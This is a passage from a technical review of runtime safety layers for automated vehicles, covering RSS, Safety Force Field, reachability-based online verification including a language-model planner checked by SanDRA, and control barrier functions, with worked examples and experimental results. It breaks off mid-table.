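where *a*<sub>lat</sub> and *b*<sub>lat</sub> are the limits on sideways acceleration and braking. The safe lateral distance is *μ* plus the two reaches added together (or just *μ*, if the cars are separating fast enough to make the sum negative). The small margin *μ* is there because no car holds its line exactly, and RSS ignores wobbles smaller than that. With illustrative limits of 0.2 and 0.8 m/s², a half-second response and *μ* = 0.1 m, two cars that hold their lanes need 0.16 m between them. If one drifts towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 1.4 m.

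A situation is dangerous only when both the longitudinal and the lateral distance are unsafe. Cars side by side on a motorway are always too close longitudinally, so a checker that tested only that distance would brake whenever another car was alongside.

The car must then carry out the proper response, which depends on which distance became unsafe last. If one car has closed in on another from behind, the rear car may move freely within the acceleration limit during the response time. After that, it must brake at its assured rate or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car may brake no harder than *B*. If a car has drifted towards its neighbour, the cars must stop moving sideways towards each other.

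In an example where a car cuts in 15 m ahead of the automated car, the lateral distance is the last to become unsafe, so the basic response requires the other driver to stop the manoeuvre and the automated car only to avoid drifting towards it. If the other driver continues, a further rule requires the automated car to brake or swerve, provided this avoids the collision without breaking its basic duties to anyone else. This rule gives no worst-case guarantee because it predicts the other car's path by assuming that it keeps its present acceleration.

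### The induction, and several cars at once

The earlier induction, with the proper response as the fallback, proves that a car following these rules never hits another from behind. The safe distance is by definition long enough for that response to work, and a stationary car may not start until the distance is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the proof to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and conclude that there would be no collisions if every road user complied. When others do not comply, the rules guarantee only legal safety.

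Each of these steps considers only one pair of cars, but on a single road a car's duties to several others can't conflict. Each duty to brake caps the car's acceleration, so obeying the lowest cap satisfies all of them. This works only because RSS, unlike Prebet and colleagues' fallback for the front car, never requires a car to speed up. The drawback is that a car behind may still run into it.

Where routes cross, a car's lateral duties can contradict each other. Its duty to one neighbouring car may be to go straight, while its duty to another may be to follow the bend. The paper resolves this by requiring cars to respond to traffic on a crossing route by braking. A car with right of way may proceed as long as the other car can still stop before the junction. If the other car is already in the junction, even against a red light, the car with right of way must brake if it has enough distance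 to do so.

The original proof of RSS was done with pen and paper. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticises RSS for stating its rules outside any formal logic, so their consequences cannot be derived mechanically, and restates them in a logic of obligation and permission. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models the longitudinal rule in KeYmaera X, proves that no collisions occur, and compiles the model into Python code with monitors that compare a simulation with the model. This proof does not cover the lateral and right-of-way rules, which contain most of the complicated definitions.

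### Safety Force Field

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) starts from the manoeuvre instead of the distance. Every road user has a safety procedure, which for a car means braking at least as hard as a fixed schedule requires while bringing sideways movement to a halt. A vehicle's claimed set is the space it could sweep out, moment by moment until it stops, by braking anywhere between this minimum and the hardest it can. Because the set includes time as a dimension, two vehicles can claim the same piece of road at different times.

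The central rule is that when claimed sets are about to intersect, everyone involved must carry out the safety procedure or do something at least as good. If the two cars brake at constant rates, the follower's claimed set extends 50 m ahead of it and the leader's closest possible stopping point is 25 m ahead of its current position, so the sets touch at a gap of 25 m. This calculation deliberately leaves out response time. Nistér and colleagues want a rule that an outside observer can check, so they leave each manufacturer to add a margin for its own delays. For the follower, which may accelerate for half a second, that margin is 15.4 m, which again brings the total to 40.4 m.

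"At least as good" has a precise meaning. A function *P*, the safety potential, measures how far two claimed sets overlap, and is zero when they do not. One choice is to add up the time between the first overlap and each vehicle's stop. If *x* is the automated car's state and *y* the other vehicle's, then by the chain rule

d*P*/d*t* = (∂*P*/∂*x*)·(d*x*/d*t*) + (∂*P*/∂*y*)·(d*y*/d*t*).

The first term depends on what the automated car does and the second on what the other vehicle does. A control (a pair of steering and acceleration values) is acceptable if it makes the first term no larger than the safety procedure would. A vehicle's claimed set never grows while it carries out the safety procedure, so its term is never positive under that procedure. If both vehicles comply, *P* cannot rise from zero and they cannot collide. The method is named after the derivative ∂*P*/∂*x*, which points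 in the direction a force would push the car.

Each driver's duties follow from this calculation without separate rules. The lead car does not have to brake, because its braking does not reduce the overlap. A car squeezed from the right may swerve left. If there are vehicles on both sides, the safety procedure itself may be the only acceptable control. This procedure is always allowed with respect to every other vehicle, so duties cannot conflict.

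Both methods assume a minimum braking rate for the following vehicle and a maximum for the leading one, and both analyze safety one pair of vehicles at a time. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* accuses NVIDIA of backing out of a proposed partnership and then imitating RSS. NVIDIA dates its own mathematical paper to 2017. The two methods still differ in ways that matter to someone choosing between them.

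| | RSS | Safety Force Field |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral and longitudinal safety | Separate distances, at least one of which must be safe | One test in space and time |
| Right of way | Part of the rules | Left to another layer |
| Response time | In the formula | Added by the manufacturer |
| Leader's hardest braking | A value for regulators to set | The physical limit |

NVIDIA argues for a joint test with the example of a lane change in a traffic jam, where a car has to move diagonally into a gap before it is a safe distance from the car behind, either longitudinally or laterally. A rule that requires at least one of those distances to be safe forbids this. The restriction matters less at low speed, because at 1 m/s, with the same braking figures, the RSS following distance is only 1.2 m, though the gap in a dense queue may be smaller than that. NVIDIA also points out that in a car park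 it isn't clear which direction is lateral. RSS has a second set of definitions for such places, based on how quickly a vehicle can change its heading and turning circle, but these add more rules to implement.

Safety Force Field leaves right of way out of its collision check, so a misread traffic light cannot switch the check off. For the same reason, a car could stop in the middle of a junction without violating Safety Force Field.

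### Around a learned planner

With either method, the layer needs the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the car's own motion, and the planner's proposal. An RSS layer computes both distances for each road user. If no pair is dangerous, the layer accepts the proposal. Otherwise, the proper response overrides part of it. If a car is too close ahead, the layer replaces only the planner's throttle or brake value, and if a car is too close alongside, it limits only the sideways movement. The layer can also test each future point of a proposed trajectory by predicting how other vehicles will move, but the result is then no more reliable than the prediction.

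A Safety Force Field layer acts directly on the controls. Ng and Fenton (2019) describe it in *Planning Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* as an independent supervisor of the main motion planner. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, the manual for its driving software, shows the output as an image with steering on one axis and acceleration on the other. Safe controls are green, unsafe ones are red, and markers show the car's control before and after the layer acts. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Workflow* defines a claimed set as the "likely" trajectory of a vehicle carrying out its safety procedure. The proof depends on the stronger definition in the introduction, because a likely trajectory does not bound what the vehicle might do. Nistér and colleagues report no experiments.

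Hoffmann and colleagues built an RSS monitor that reads the messages between the car's software components. Every 100 ms it checks that it has received recent data on the car and its surroundings and that every nearby object is at least the RSS minimum distance away. This condition is written in signal temporal logic, a language for specifying how measured signals must behave within given times. When the condition is not met, the monitor sends commands that override the actuators and apply the proper response. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the verification uses less than 1% of the platform's processing capacity, and they demonstrate the system on overtaking manoeuvres in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

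The low overhead is credible because the check is a few lines of arithmetic per object. The response time is harder to justify. The paper sets it to 100 ms, the interval between checks, but the data can be 100 ms old when the monitor uses them, and brakes take time to build up force. For the two cars, a response time of 0.1 s shortens the required gap from 40.4 to 28.0 m, which would be unsafe if the layer took half a second to respond. The paper also prints the lateral formula with one sign reversed. In the illustration above, with both cars drifting toward each other at 1 m/s, this cuts the required distance from 2.7 m to about 1.2 m, so builders should copy the formula from its original source.

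The extended monitor's main addition is a check for brakes that are about to fail. Cars contain protection devices that shut systems down to prevent damage. One of them cuts the power if the motor drives the car for more than half a second during hard braking. RSS assumes fixed braking limits and does not account for this. The extended monitor estimates how long the brakes will remain available and checks whether the car could stop in that time. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² takes 5 s to stop. If the brakes may fail in 4 s, the required braking rises to 5 m/s². If they may fail in less than 2.5 s, even 8 m/s² is not enough and the car has to look for an evasive manoeuvre.

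*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test on a neural planner. It added a guard to TransFuser v6, a network that drives from camera, lidar and radar data, without changing the network's weights. The guard checked each command against five rules before it reached the simulated car, and replaced any command that broke a rule with the nearest one that satisfied all five. The central rule uses an RSS-style distance to any obstacle near the network's planned path. The others cover speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed.

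The distance calculation omits the follower's acceleration during the response time, so it gives 35 m for the two cars instead of 40.4 m. The guard partly makes up for this by blocking the throttle while an obstacle is on the path, since a car that can't accelerate needs only 35 m. It doesn't block the throttle if the obstacle is clearly pulling away.

The test used Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 100 pairs of short routes. Each pair presents the same hazard once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones. Each route was run three times.

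| | Network alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Clean completions, unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Clean completions, familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with the surroundings | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

Timeouts also rose, by 5 to 8 percentage points. The benchmark's driving score, which rewards progress and deducts for every infraction, barely changed on unfamiliar routes (79.5 to 80.0) and fell on familiar ones (90.2 to 86.7). The guard can only restrict the network's commands, so when the network steered into the oncoming lane, the guard stopped the car and left it in that lane.

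These results are good evidence that simple distance rules can prevent crashes that a strong network would have caused, but weaker evidence for RSS in particular. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues evaluated the five rules together, and their figures for the network alone come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, not from a new run on the same machines. Collisions with vehicles, which the following distance most directly addresses, fell the least. If the rates are out of 300 runs, they fell from 14 to 10, which could easily be chance. The remaining collisions show that the conditions of the RSS proof did not hold, so the guard is best seen as a rule-based check that borrows a formula from RSS. Guan and colleagues note that most public work on end-to-end driving likewise reports empirical improvements and no formal guarantee.

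### Reasonable assumptions and real crashes

The most persistent criticism of RSS is that its safety depends on values that someone has to choose. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this, because a follower that allowed for the leader stopping instantly would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set the values, and they allow the leader's assumed maximum braking to be lower than its physical limit. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites later work that tried to calibrate the values against recordings of human driving.

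Suppose a regulator sets the leader's braking limit at 6 m/s² and the follower keeps the resulting 32 m gap, but the leader brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case, the follower hits it at about 8 m/s (29 km/h). Under RSS, the leader is responsible because it braked harder than the rules allow, and the automated follower is not at fault. Safety Force Field avoids this particular case by using the physical braking limit, which requires longer gaps.

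Hidden road users are harder to handle. A car that allowed for a fast vehicle behind every building could never leave a side street, so RSS lets it assume that hidden vehicles stay below a certain speed, which depends on the location. RSS also lets the car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car won't step out in front of it, although careful drivers slow down on residential streets to avoid exactly that accident. Nistér and colleagues instead place imaginary road users behind parked cars and at blind corners, wherever they "could reasonably be expected". This is more cautious in principle, but someone again has to choose a number to define "reasonably".

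On a motorway, the car in front may hide a stopped vehicle. A follower travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, but drivers often leave a smaller gap. RSS lets the follower assume that the car in front is keeping its own safe distance. If that car swerves away at the last moment, the follower may hit the stopped vehicle and endanger its own passengers despite obeying the rules. The car that broke the rules was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that it is unclear who is to blame.

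No rule can prevent every crash on a shared road, and a rule that tried to would never let the car drive. A safety rule therefore needs some assumptions about how other road users behave, but this doesn't justify the particular assumptions in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A manufacturer that claims legal safety under RSS should publish the values it assumes and report how often real traffic exceeds them.

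*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) notes that RSS and similar methods work on distances and speeds, and were not designed to catch a network that misinterprets an instruction to turn or detects an object that isn't there. A wrong turn need not be dangerous, and the checker will still stop the car from hitting any object in its data. It is worse if an object is missing from that data. Nistér and colleagues propose running the calculation separately on three perception systems and allowing only the controls that the majority accept. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard takes its object detections from the network it supervises, but also reads the radar returns directly. In one run the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated towards it, and the guard used the radar returns to stop the car.

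## Checking plans with reachable sets and a stored fail-safe manoeuvre

RSS and Safety Force Field work from the speeds of pairs of vehicles and the distances between them. Online verification instead checks the planned trajectory while the car is driving. In each cycle, the safety layer computes all the space that other road users could occupy over the next few seconds. It then adds a manoeuvre that ends in a safe state to the end of the planner's trajectory, and accepts the combined plan only if the car stays clear of that space throughout. Otherwise, the car executes the manoeuvre stored in the previous cycle.

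*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) accepts a plan if the space the car may occupy never overlaps the space other road users may occupy at the same time. A plan that meets this criterion is safe within the limits of the model. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Much of the later work comes from Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich.

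### Which movements to predict

Most planners predict what each road user will probably do, for instance that a car will hold its speed. A plan that avoids only these probable movements can fail if someone does something less likely. But a planner that avoided every physically possible movement could never pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road, because that car could always cross the centre line.

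*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) describes software that predicts every physically possible movement of other road users except those that traffic rules forbid. The prediction includes emergency braking, full acceleration and sudden lane changes, but not driving at 120 km/h through a town. Each rule only removes movements from the prediction, so omitting a rule makes the safety layer more cautious, not less safe. If a road user breaks a rule, the software adapts its prediction for that road user. It also adds imaginary road users where the sensors cannot see.

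Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, define three sets for the check:

- The occupancy *O*(*t*) contains every point that some other road user could cover at time *t*.
- The collision-free set *F*(*t*) contains every state *x* in which the car's own outline, occ(*x*), does not touch the occupancy: *F*(*t*) = {*x* : occ(*x*) ∩ *O*(*t*) = ∅}.
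- The invariably safe set *S*(*t*) contains every state in *F*(*t*) from which some control law keeps the car in *F*(*t*′) at all later times *t*′.

*F*(*t*) is a safe set and *S*(*t*) is an invariant set, but both change from moment to moment as the traffic moves.

The software can rarely compute these sets exactly, so it approximates them, and the proof holds only if each approximation errs in the right direction. The computed occupancy has to contain the true one (an over-approximation), so that a plan that avoids it also avoids every movement the model allows. The computed *S*(*t*) has to lie inside the true one (an under-approximation), so that every state in it is recoverable. Pek and Althoff build their *S*(*t*) from states with enough room to brake behind the car ahead and states with enough room to swerve into the next lane.

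### Half a second of plan, then the brakes

A planner's trajectory usually covers several seconds, and the predicted occupancies grow with time, so a checker that had to verify the whole trajectory would reject many trajectories. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, verify only a short first part of the trajectory and attach a fail-safe trajectory that stops the car in a designated safe area. Together, the two parts serve as the stored fallback in the four-step induction.

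The length of the first part is a design choice. Pek and Althoff start the fail-safe trajectory at the time-to-react, the last moment along the planned trajectory at which the car is still in *S*(*t*). How hard the car brakes is another design choice. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a trade-off between the comfort of a fail-safe manoeuvre and the probability of needing it. A gentle stop takes longer, so the layer has to predict further ahead, and the larger predicted occupancies lead it to reject more plans.

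In the example of two cars in one lane, suppose that the follower's plan holds 20 m/s for 0.5 s and then brakes at 4 m/s². The leader's occupancy stretches forward from where its rear bumper would be if it braked at 8 m/s² from now on. Only this rear edge matters to the follower. With an initial gap of 36 m, the check looks like this:

| Time | Distance covered by follower | Least distance covered by leader | Gap left |
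|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 9 m | 35 m |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | 21 m | 29 m |
| 2.5 s | 42 m | 25 m | 19 m |
| 3.5 s | 52 m | 25 m | 9 m |
| 5.5 s | 60 m | 25 m | 1 m |

The sets never overlap, so the checker accepts the plan. The gap it needs is 10 + 50 − 25 = 35 m.

As with Prebet and colleagues' condition, this distance is shorter than the 40.4 m RSS requires because the layer checks the trajectory the car will execute, so it doesn't have to allow for a follower that accelerates.

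Each check holds for only one trajectory, so the layer has to repeat it for every new proposal. The trajectory has to include any delay in the brakes, and the car has to follow it closely. Pek and Althoff suggest enlarging the obstacles to cover tracking errors, or computing the set of states that the car could reach around its trajectory, but they do neither in their own work.

A fallback that can swerve needs a much smaller gap. In Pek and Althoff's formula, the time needed to enter the next lane is √(2*d*/*a*) plus the steering delay, where *d* is the sideways distance and *a* the sideways acceleration. For a 3.5 m lane, 4 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the car needs 1.8 s. In that time, the gap to a leader braking at 8 m/s² shrinks by about 13 m, so a 13 m gap is enough instead of 35 m, provided the next lane is free. The formula leaves out the time to straighten up again, and the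 car still has to reach a safe state in its new lane, so the complete trajectory has to pass the check.

### Recorded traffic and a test car

Pek and colleagues ran their layer on real traffic they had recorded from a BMW 7 Series. The layer received a new plan every 0.6 s and took 177 ms on average to check it. Koschi, a co-author, reprints the study in his dissertation.

In the first scenario, the automated car had to turn left across the path of an oncoming vehicle and a cyclist. Its early plans passed the check, but from 2.4 s onwards the layer could no longer rule out a collision with the oncoming vehicle inside the junction, because the car might have to wait there for the cyclist. The stored manoeuvre therefore stopped the car before the junction. Once the cyclist had gone by, at 5.4 s, a new plan passed the check and the car turned ahead of the oncoming traffic. Fail-safe trajectories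 could not end in the junction because it did not count as a safe area, a restriction that Safety Force Field does not have.

In the second scenario, a pedestrian looking at his phone walks into the road. Pek and colleagues had widened the prediction for this one pedestrian to include crossing in front of traffic, which the rules would normally exclude. The layer rejected the next three plans, and the stored manoeuvre slowed the car until he had crossed. The result has limited generality because somebody has to decide which pedestrians need the wider prediction.

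The study also tested the safety layer with three different planners. Two avoided the most likely movements of other road users. The third ignored other road users, to imitate a reinforcement learner that had not yet learned to avoid collisions. All three drove both scenarios safely. The third planner approached the junction faster, so the fail-safe trajectory had to brake at up to 6 m/s², and the car then stood still for less than two seconds. In the pedestrian scenario, it averaged 6.36 m/s, slightly more than the first planner's 6.09 m/s. This is direct evidence that the method doesn't depend on a good planner, but it comes from a handful of recordings in which the other road users could not react to the automated car.

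Pek and Althoff drove a test car in 127 experiments. When one of their planners chose random speeds and weaved from side to side, the layer still stopped the car in front of a foam dummy vehicle. When a simulated car cut in and braked hard, the test car swerved onto the shoulder with a sideways acceleration of 4.1 m/s². It also swerved around a foam pedestrian, with a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s². Each check took 13 to 26 ms.

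To see how often the layer would intervene in ordinary traffic, they recorded four drives by a human along a 17 km route near Munich and ran the check afterwards, with the driver's current input as the plan. On the drive with the most rejections, the layer failed to verify 101 of 6,157 plans (1.64%). Pek and Althoff examined each case by hand:

- 47 rejections were justified. In 26 the driver was following too closely, in 18 the car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain, and in three a pedestrian had stepped into the road.
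- 54 were not. The prediction lacked right-of-way rules in 33 cases, the optimisation software failed to find a fail-safe trajectory in 14, and seven came from a single car that had driven off the edge of the map.

The worst unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30%. A learned planner might do better or worse than this driver.

These figures also depend on how hard other vehicles can brake. The predictions in these experiments assumed a limit of 5 m/s², which many cars can exceed in an emergency stop. With that limit, the follower in the two-car example would need a gap of only 20 m to hold its speed for half a second. If the leader then braked at 8 m/s², the follower would hit it at about 11 m/s (39 km/h). Set-based prediction covers every movement within the assumed limits, so engineers have to justify those limits, as they do under RSS.

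### A language model proposes, reachability analysis removes

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) applied the method to a large language model, a planner that nobody can verify directly. Such a model can describe a traffic scene sensibly and still choose an action that requires more braking than the car can deliver. Their system, SanDRA, turns the scene into a text description (road type, weather, speeds, distances) and asks the model for a few pairs of actions, each with one longitudinal and one lateral action, ranked from best to worst.

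SanDRA then translates each action into linear temporal logic over finite traces, a language for describing finite sequences of states. **G** means "always" and **F** means "eventually", so **FG** means "at some point, and from then on".

| Action | Formula |
|---|---|
| Keep speed | **G**(−0.2 ≤ *a* ≤ 0.2 m/s²) |
| Accelerate | **G**(*a* > 0.2 m/s²) |
| Decelerate | **G**(*a* < −0.2 m/s²) |
| Stop | **FG**(−0.1 ≤ *v* ≤ 0.1 m/s) |
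| Follow lane | **G**(in current lane) |
| Change left or right | **FG**(in left lane) or **FG**(in right lane) |

The formula for a pair, φ, joins its two parts with "and". It can also include German traffic rules, joined in the same way: keep a safe distance, don't brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limit. Reachability analysis then computes *R<sub>k</sub>*(φ), the set of states that the car could be in at time step *k* if it follows a drivable trajectory that satisfies φ and avoids all predicted occupancies. If this set is empty at any step up to the horizon, SanDRA discards the pair and tries the next. It sends the first pair that passes this check to the controller, or gives the pair's reachable sets to a trajectory planner as limits. If no pair passes, or the language model doesn't answer in time, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

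SanDRA over-approximates the reachable set of its own car, so an empty set proves that an action has no safe trajectory, but a non-empty set doesn't prove that one exists. In a T-junction example from Koschi's dissertation, the computed set still contained possible evasive manoeuvres for a car that waited 0.4 s before reacting, but the trajectory that the optimiser found needed an acceleration of 10.9 m/s², more than the car's limit of 10 m/s². An action that passes SanDRA's check therefore still needs a concrete trajectory with a fail-safe ending to guarantee its safety.

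In the open-loop tests, SanDRA made one decision in each of 800 recorded urban scenes but did not drive. The check used the other vehicles' recorded movements, as though the car could foresee them, and left out the traffic rules. The table gives the results by type of action.

| Action type | First choice safe | One of three safe | First choice matches driver | One of three matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
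| Keep speed | 90.8% | 98.8% | 51.8% | 85.0% |
| Accelerate | 85.5% | 97.9% | 11.0% | 35.4% |
| Decelerate | 92.0% | 99.0% | 25.0% | 68.2% |
| Follow lane | 90.5% | 98.8% | 40.4% | 74.9% |
| Change left | 83.9% | 98.2% | 1.8% | 33.9% |
| Change right | 74.3% | 97.1% | 0.0% | 20.0% |

The first choice failed the check in about one in ten scenes, and more often for lane changes. Fine-tuning on recorded motorway driving raised the share of safe first choices above 99%. Writing the traffic rules into the prompt made little difference, so Lin and colleagues put them into the formulas instead.

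The closed-loop tests compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving agent based on a language model, in a simple motorway simulator called highway-env. The three settings were four lanes with moderate traffic, four lanes with dense traffic, and five lanes with dense traffic. Each setting had ten starting situations, each run three times for 30 steps (six seconds). The table cells give results for the three settings in that order. "Likely" means that SanDRA assumed other cars would hold their speed, and "set-based" means that it allowed for all their possible movements.

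| | Runs without a collision (%) | Steps at a safe distance | Steps without unjustified hard braking | Steps with no collision or violation | Distance (m) | Steps on fallback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93 / 53 / 77 | 15.7 / 12.1 / 13.8 | 24.4 / 14.7 / 19.6 | 12.3 / 8.0 / 9.6 | 117 / 95 / 102 | – |
| Likely, no rules | 83 / 73 / 83 | 23.3 / 17.5 / 16.9 | 21.7 / 19.5 / 20.6 | 15.3 / 10.9 / 11.1 | 114 / 94 / 99 | 6.5 / 6.8 / 7.3 |
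| Likely, rules | 100 / 97 / 100 | 28.5 / 27.2 / 27.5 | 26.8 / 26.3 / 27.2 | 20.0 / 19.9 / 20.3 | 84 / 68 / 73 | 25.2 / 25.0 / 26.1 |
| Set-based, no rules | 100 / 100 / 100 | 25.0 / 21.4 / 19.6 | 16.2 / 14.3 / 13.7 | 16.5 / 14.1 / 13.1 | 114 / 89 / 86 | 3.8 / 7.4 / 7.9 |
| Set-based, rules | 100 / 100 / 100 | 28.4 / 27.7 / 27.6 | 25.3 / 23.9 / 23.3 | 20.8 / 20.9 / 20.2 | 86 / 70 / 72 | 25.9 / 26.9 / 25.8 |

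Without the rules, switching to set-based prediction removed every collision and left the fallback active about as often as before, but the car braked abruptly without justification more often. Adding the rules to the set-based check raised the fallback's share of the driving from 4–8% to about 26% and cut the distance covered by 16–25%. Lin and colleagues attribute most of this to the simulator, which usually started the car too close to the one ahead, so its first several steps were emergency braking to obey the distance rule.

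Worst-case prediction therefore had a smaller drawback here than traffic law, but its task was also easier. The set-based check covered only the next 1.6 s, which is too short for a car to stop from motorway speed, while the traffic-law check covered 3 s. The fallback in the simulator was a stronger braking command, not a stored trajectory that the layer had verified beforehand. The absence of collisions is an empirical result from short runs in which the other cars followed a standard car-following model.

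### When the answer comes late

The time a check takes depends on how much it covers. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) reports 64 s to prove one planned trajectory safe among six other vehicles. The proof accounts for disturbances and measurement errors while a feedback controller follows the trajectory. A check this slow could be used during design but not while driving. The much faster checks on Pek and Althoff's test car did not include this analysis of tracking errors.

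Computing time also varies from one cycle to the next because the number of road users changes. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff therefore start with a coarse model that gives a quick, cautious answer, then refine it while time remains. If time runs out early, the layer may reject a safe plan, but its answer is still sound.

SanDRA's safety check took 33 ms on average, while its language-model planner took 5.56 s to answer with GPT-4o and 0.67 s with a smaller local model. Both models are too slow for the closed-loop tests, which used one decision every 0.2 s. Checking all 12 combinations of actions took less time than waiting for either model, so the language model isn't needed to find the safe actions, though it is useful for choosing well among them.

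One line of work, which began in autonomous racing, treats a late trajectory as a fault in itself. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed a separate supervisor for a race car, so that teams could get approval for software that uses AI or changes often. The first version tested a long list of safety-relevant features of each trajectory, but had limitations when other vehicles were moving. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) adds a time safeguard, in which the supervisor reports a fault as soon as the time since the last valid trajectory arrived, *t* − *t*<sub>recv</sub>, exceeds a fixed limit. The paper cites a benchmark of 100 ms for an automated vehicle's response, compared with 700 to 1,500 ms for a human driver.

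Moller and colleagues ran the supervisor on an 800 MHz real-time processor, separate from the main computer. A check took 1.1 ms on average and 1.2 ms at worst. A much faster desktop machine averaged 0.17 ms but sometimes needed 1.5 ms, so the slower processor is the better choice for a layer that has to meet deadlines. So far, the supervisor tests only whether the trajectory looks plausible and the car could physically follow it. It doesn't check for obstacles, and the fallback is unfinished, so these times are little help in predicting whether a full reachability check would run fast enough on such a processor.

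### When no safe option is left

When a plan is rejected, the car can try other behaviours before resorting to its fail-safe manoeuvre. An arbitration graph is a hierarchy of driving behaviours, such as following the lane, changing lane and parking, in which selectors called arbitrators choose the best behaviour that applies. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, the arbitrator verifies its first choice and, if that fails, tries the next. If no ordinary behaviour passes, it has three fallbacks, tried in order: continuing the last planned trajectory, executing the fail-safe trajectory, and making an emergency stop, which doesn't have to pass verification.

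In one simulated test, the lane-change behaviour was deliberately made too optimistic. Without verification, the car began to change lanes at 1.9 s and collided with a fast vehicle approaching from behind at 5.3 s. With verification, the fail-safe trajectory for the lane change overlapped the other vehicle's worst-case occupancy, so the arbitrator chose to follow the lane instead and let the vehicle pass. SanDRA's ranked list uses the same idea of falling back on a second choice, but one staged case is weak evidence of how often a second choice is available.

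Every manoeuvre on the list may fail the check. Lin and colleagues describe a car approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s, with the instruction to "drive faster". The language model's first suggestion was to accelerate and move to the right lane. The reachable set became empty after 2.4 s, because the car ahead might occupy all the remaining space. The second suggestion, to keep speed and move right, also failed. The third, to slow down in the same lane, passed even with set-based prediction. Adding the traffic rules made its set empty too, because the car was too close to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, which the rules forbid without a reason.

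In this last case, the set is empty because the rules contradict each other from the car's present state, not because a crash is coming. SanDRA resolves the conflict by counting a fail-safe manoeuvre as a valid reason for hard braking, and the car stops. Lin and colleagues suggest that relaxing the rules, or repairing trajectories that break them, would reduce these stops.

If the set is empty even without the rules, the car has no evasive manoeuvre left against the predicted movements. The software can detect this quickly. In Koschi's three examples, computing the reachable set took 1 ms or less when no options remained, compared with 28 to 86 ms when some did. By then, only a manoeuvre stored earlier can help, and only if the other road users have stayed within the limits that the layer assumed when it verified that manoeuvre. SanDRA's closed-loop tests had no stored manoeuvre. When the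 layer enforced the rules but predicted only likely movements, one of the 30 runs in dense four-lane traffic ended in a collision. Lin and colleagues explain that emergency braking can fail when the car already has no safe action left.

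## Filtering a neural policy with control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits the command the car is about to execute, whereas a reachability check accepts or rejects a whole plan. It leaves the learned planner's commands unchanged while the car has plenty of safety margin and restricts them more tightly as the margin shrinks. This takes far less computation than predicting every possible movement of the traffic, but the safety guarantee holds only if the car can always carry out the restricted command, and limited braking can make that impossible.

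### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cruise control and lane keeping in mind. Let *h*(*x*) be a smooth function of the state that is zero or positive in the set where the car should stay, and negative outside it. The car's motion must depend linearly on its command *a*, so that d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*a*. Then *h* is a control barrier function if every state in the set has at least one command, within the car's limits, that satisfies

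d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(*h*) = γ*h*, and γ is called the decay rate.

At the edge of the set, *h* is zero, so the condition does not let it fall further. A car that starts inside the set and always satisfies the condition therefore stays inside, a property called forward invariance. With a constant decay rate, *h* at time *t* is at least *h*(0)e<sup>−γ*t*</sup>, which never reaches zero. Some earlier versions of the method did not let *h* decrease, which would have stopped a car 200 m behind another from closing the gap. If a disturbance pushes the car out of the set, *h* becomes negative and the condition makes it rise again.

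The filter then finds the command closest to the planner's proposal *a*<sub>des</sub>:

minimise (*a* − *a*<sub>des</sub>)² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h* and *a*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *a* ≤ *a*<sub>max</sub>.

This is a quadratic program, with a quadratic quantity to minimise and linear constraints. Computers solve small ones very quickly. Ames and colleagues cite related programs that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale cars. The command also changes gradually near the boundary, which helps to avoid chattering. They prove that the change is gradual for a filter without limits on the command, and note that the proof does not extend to one with limits.

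### The two cars with a headway rule

For cruise control, Ames and colleagues use the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in km/h. In metres per second, that is 1.8 times the speed. If *D* is the gap, *v* the follower's speed and *u* the leader's, then

*h* = *D* − 1.8*v* and d*h*/d*t* = (*u* − *v*) − 1.8*a*.

With a decay rate of 0.5 per second, the barrier condition becomes a cap on the follower's acceleration:

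*a* ≤ (*u* − *v* + 0.5*h*)/1.8.

The follower travels at 20 m/s in every row below.

| Gap | Leader's speed | *h* | Cap on acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
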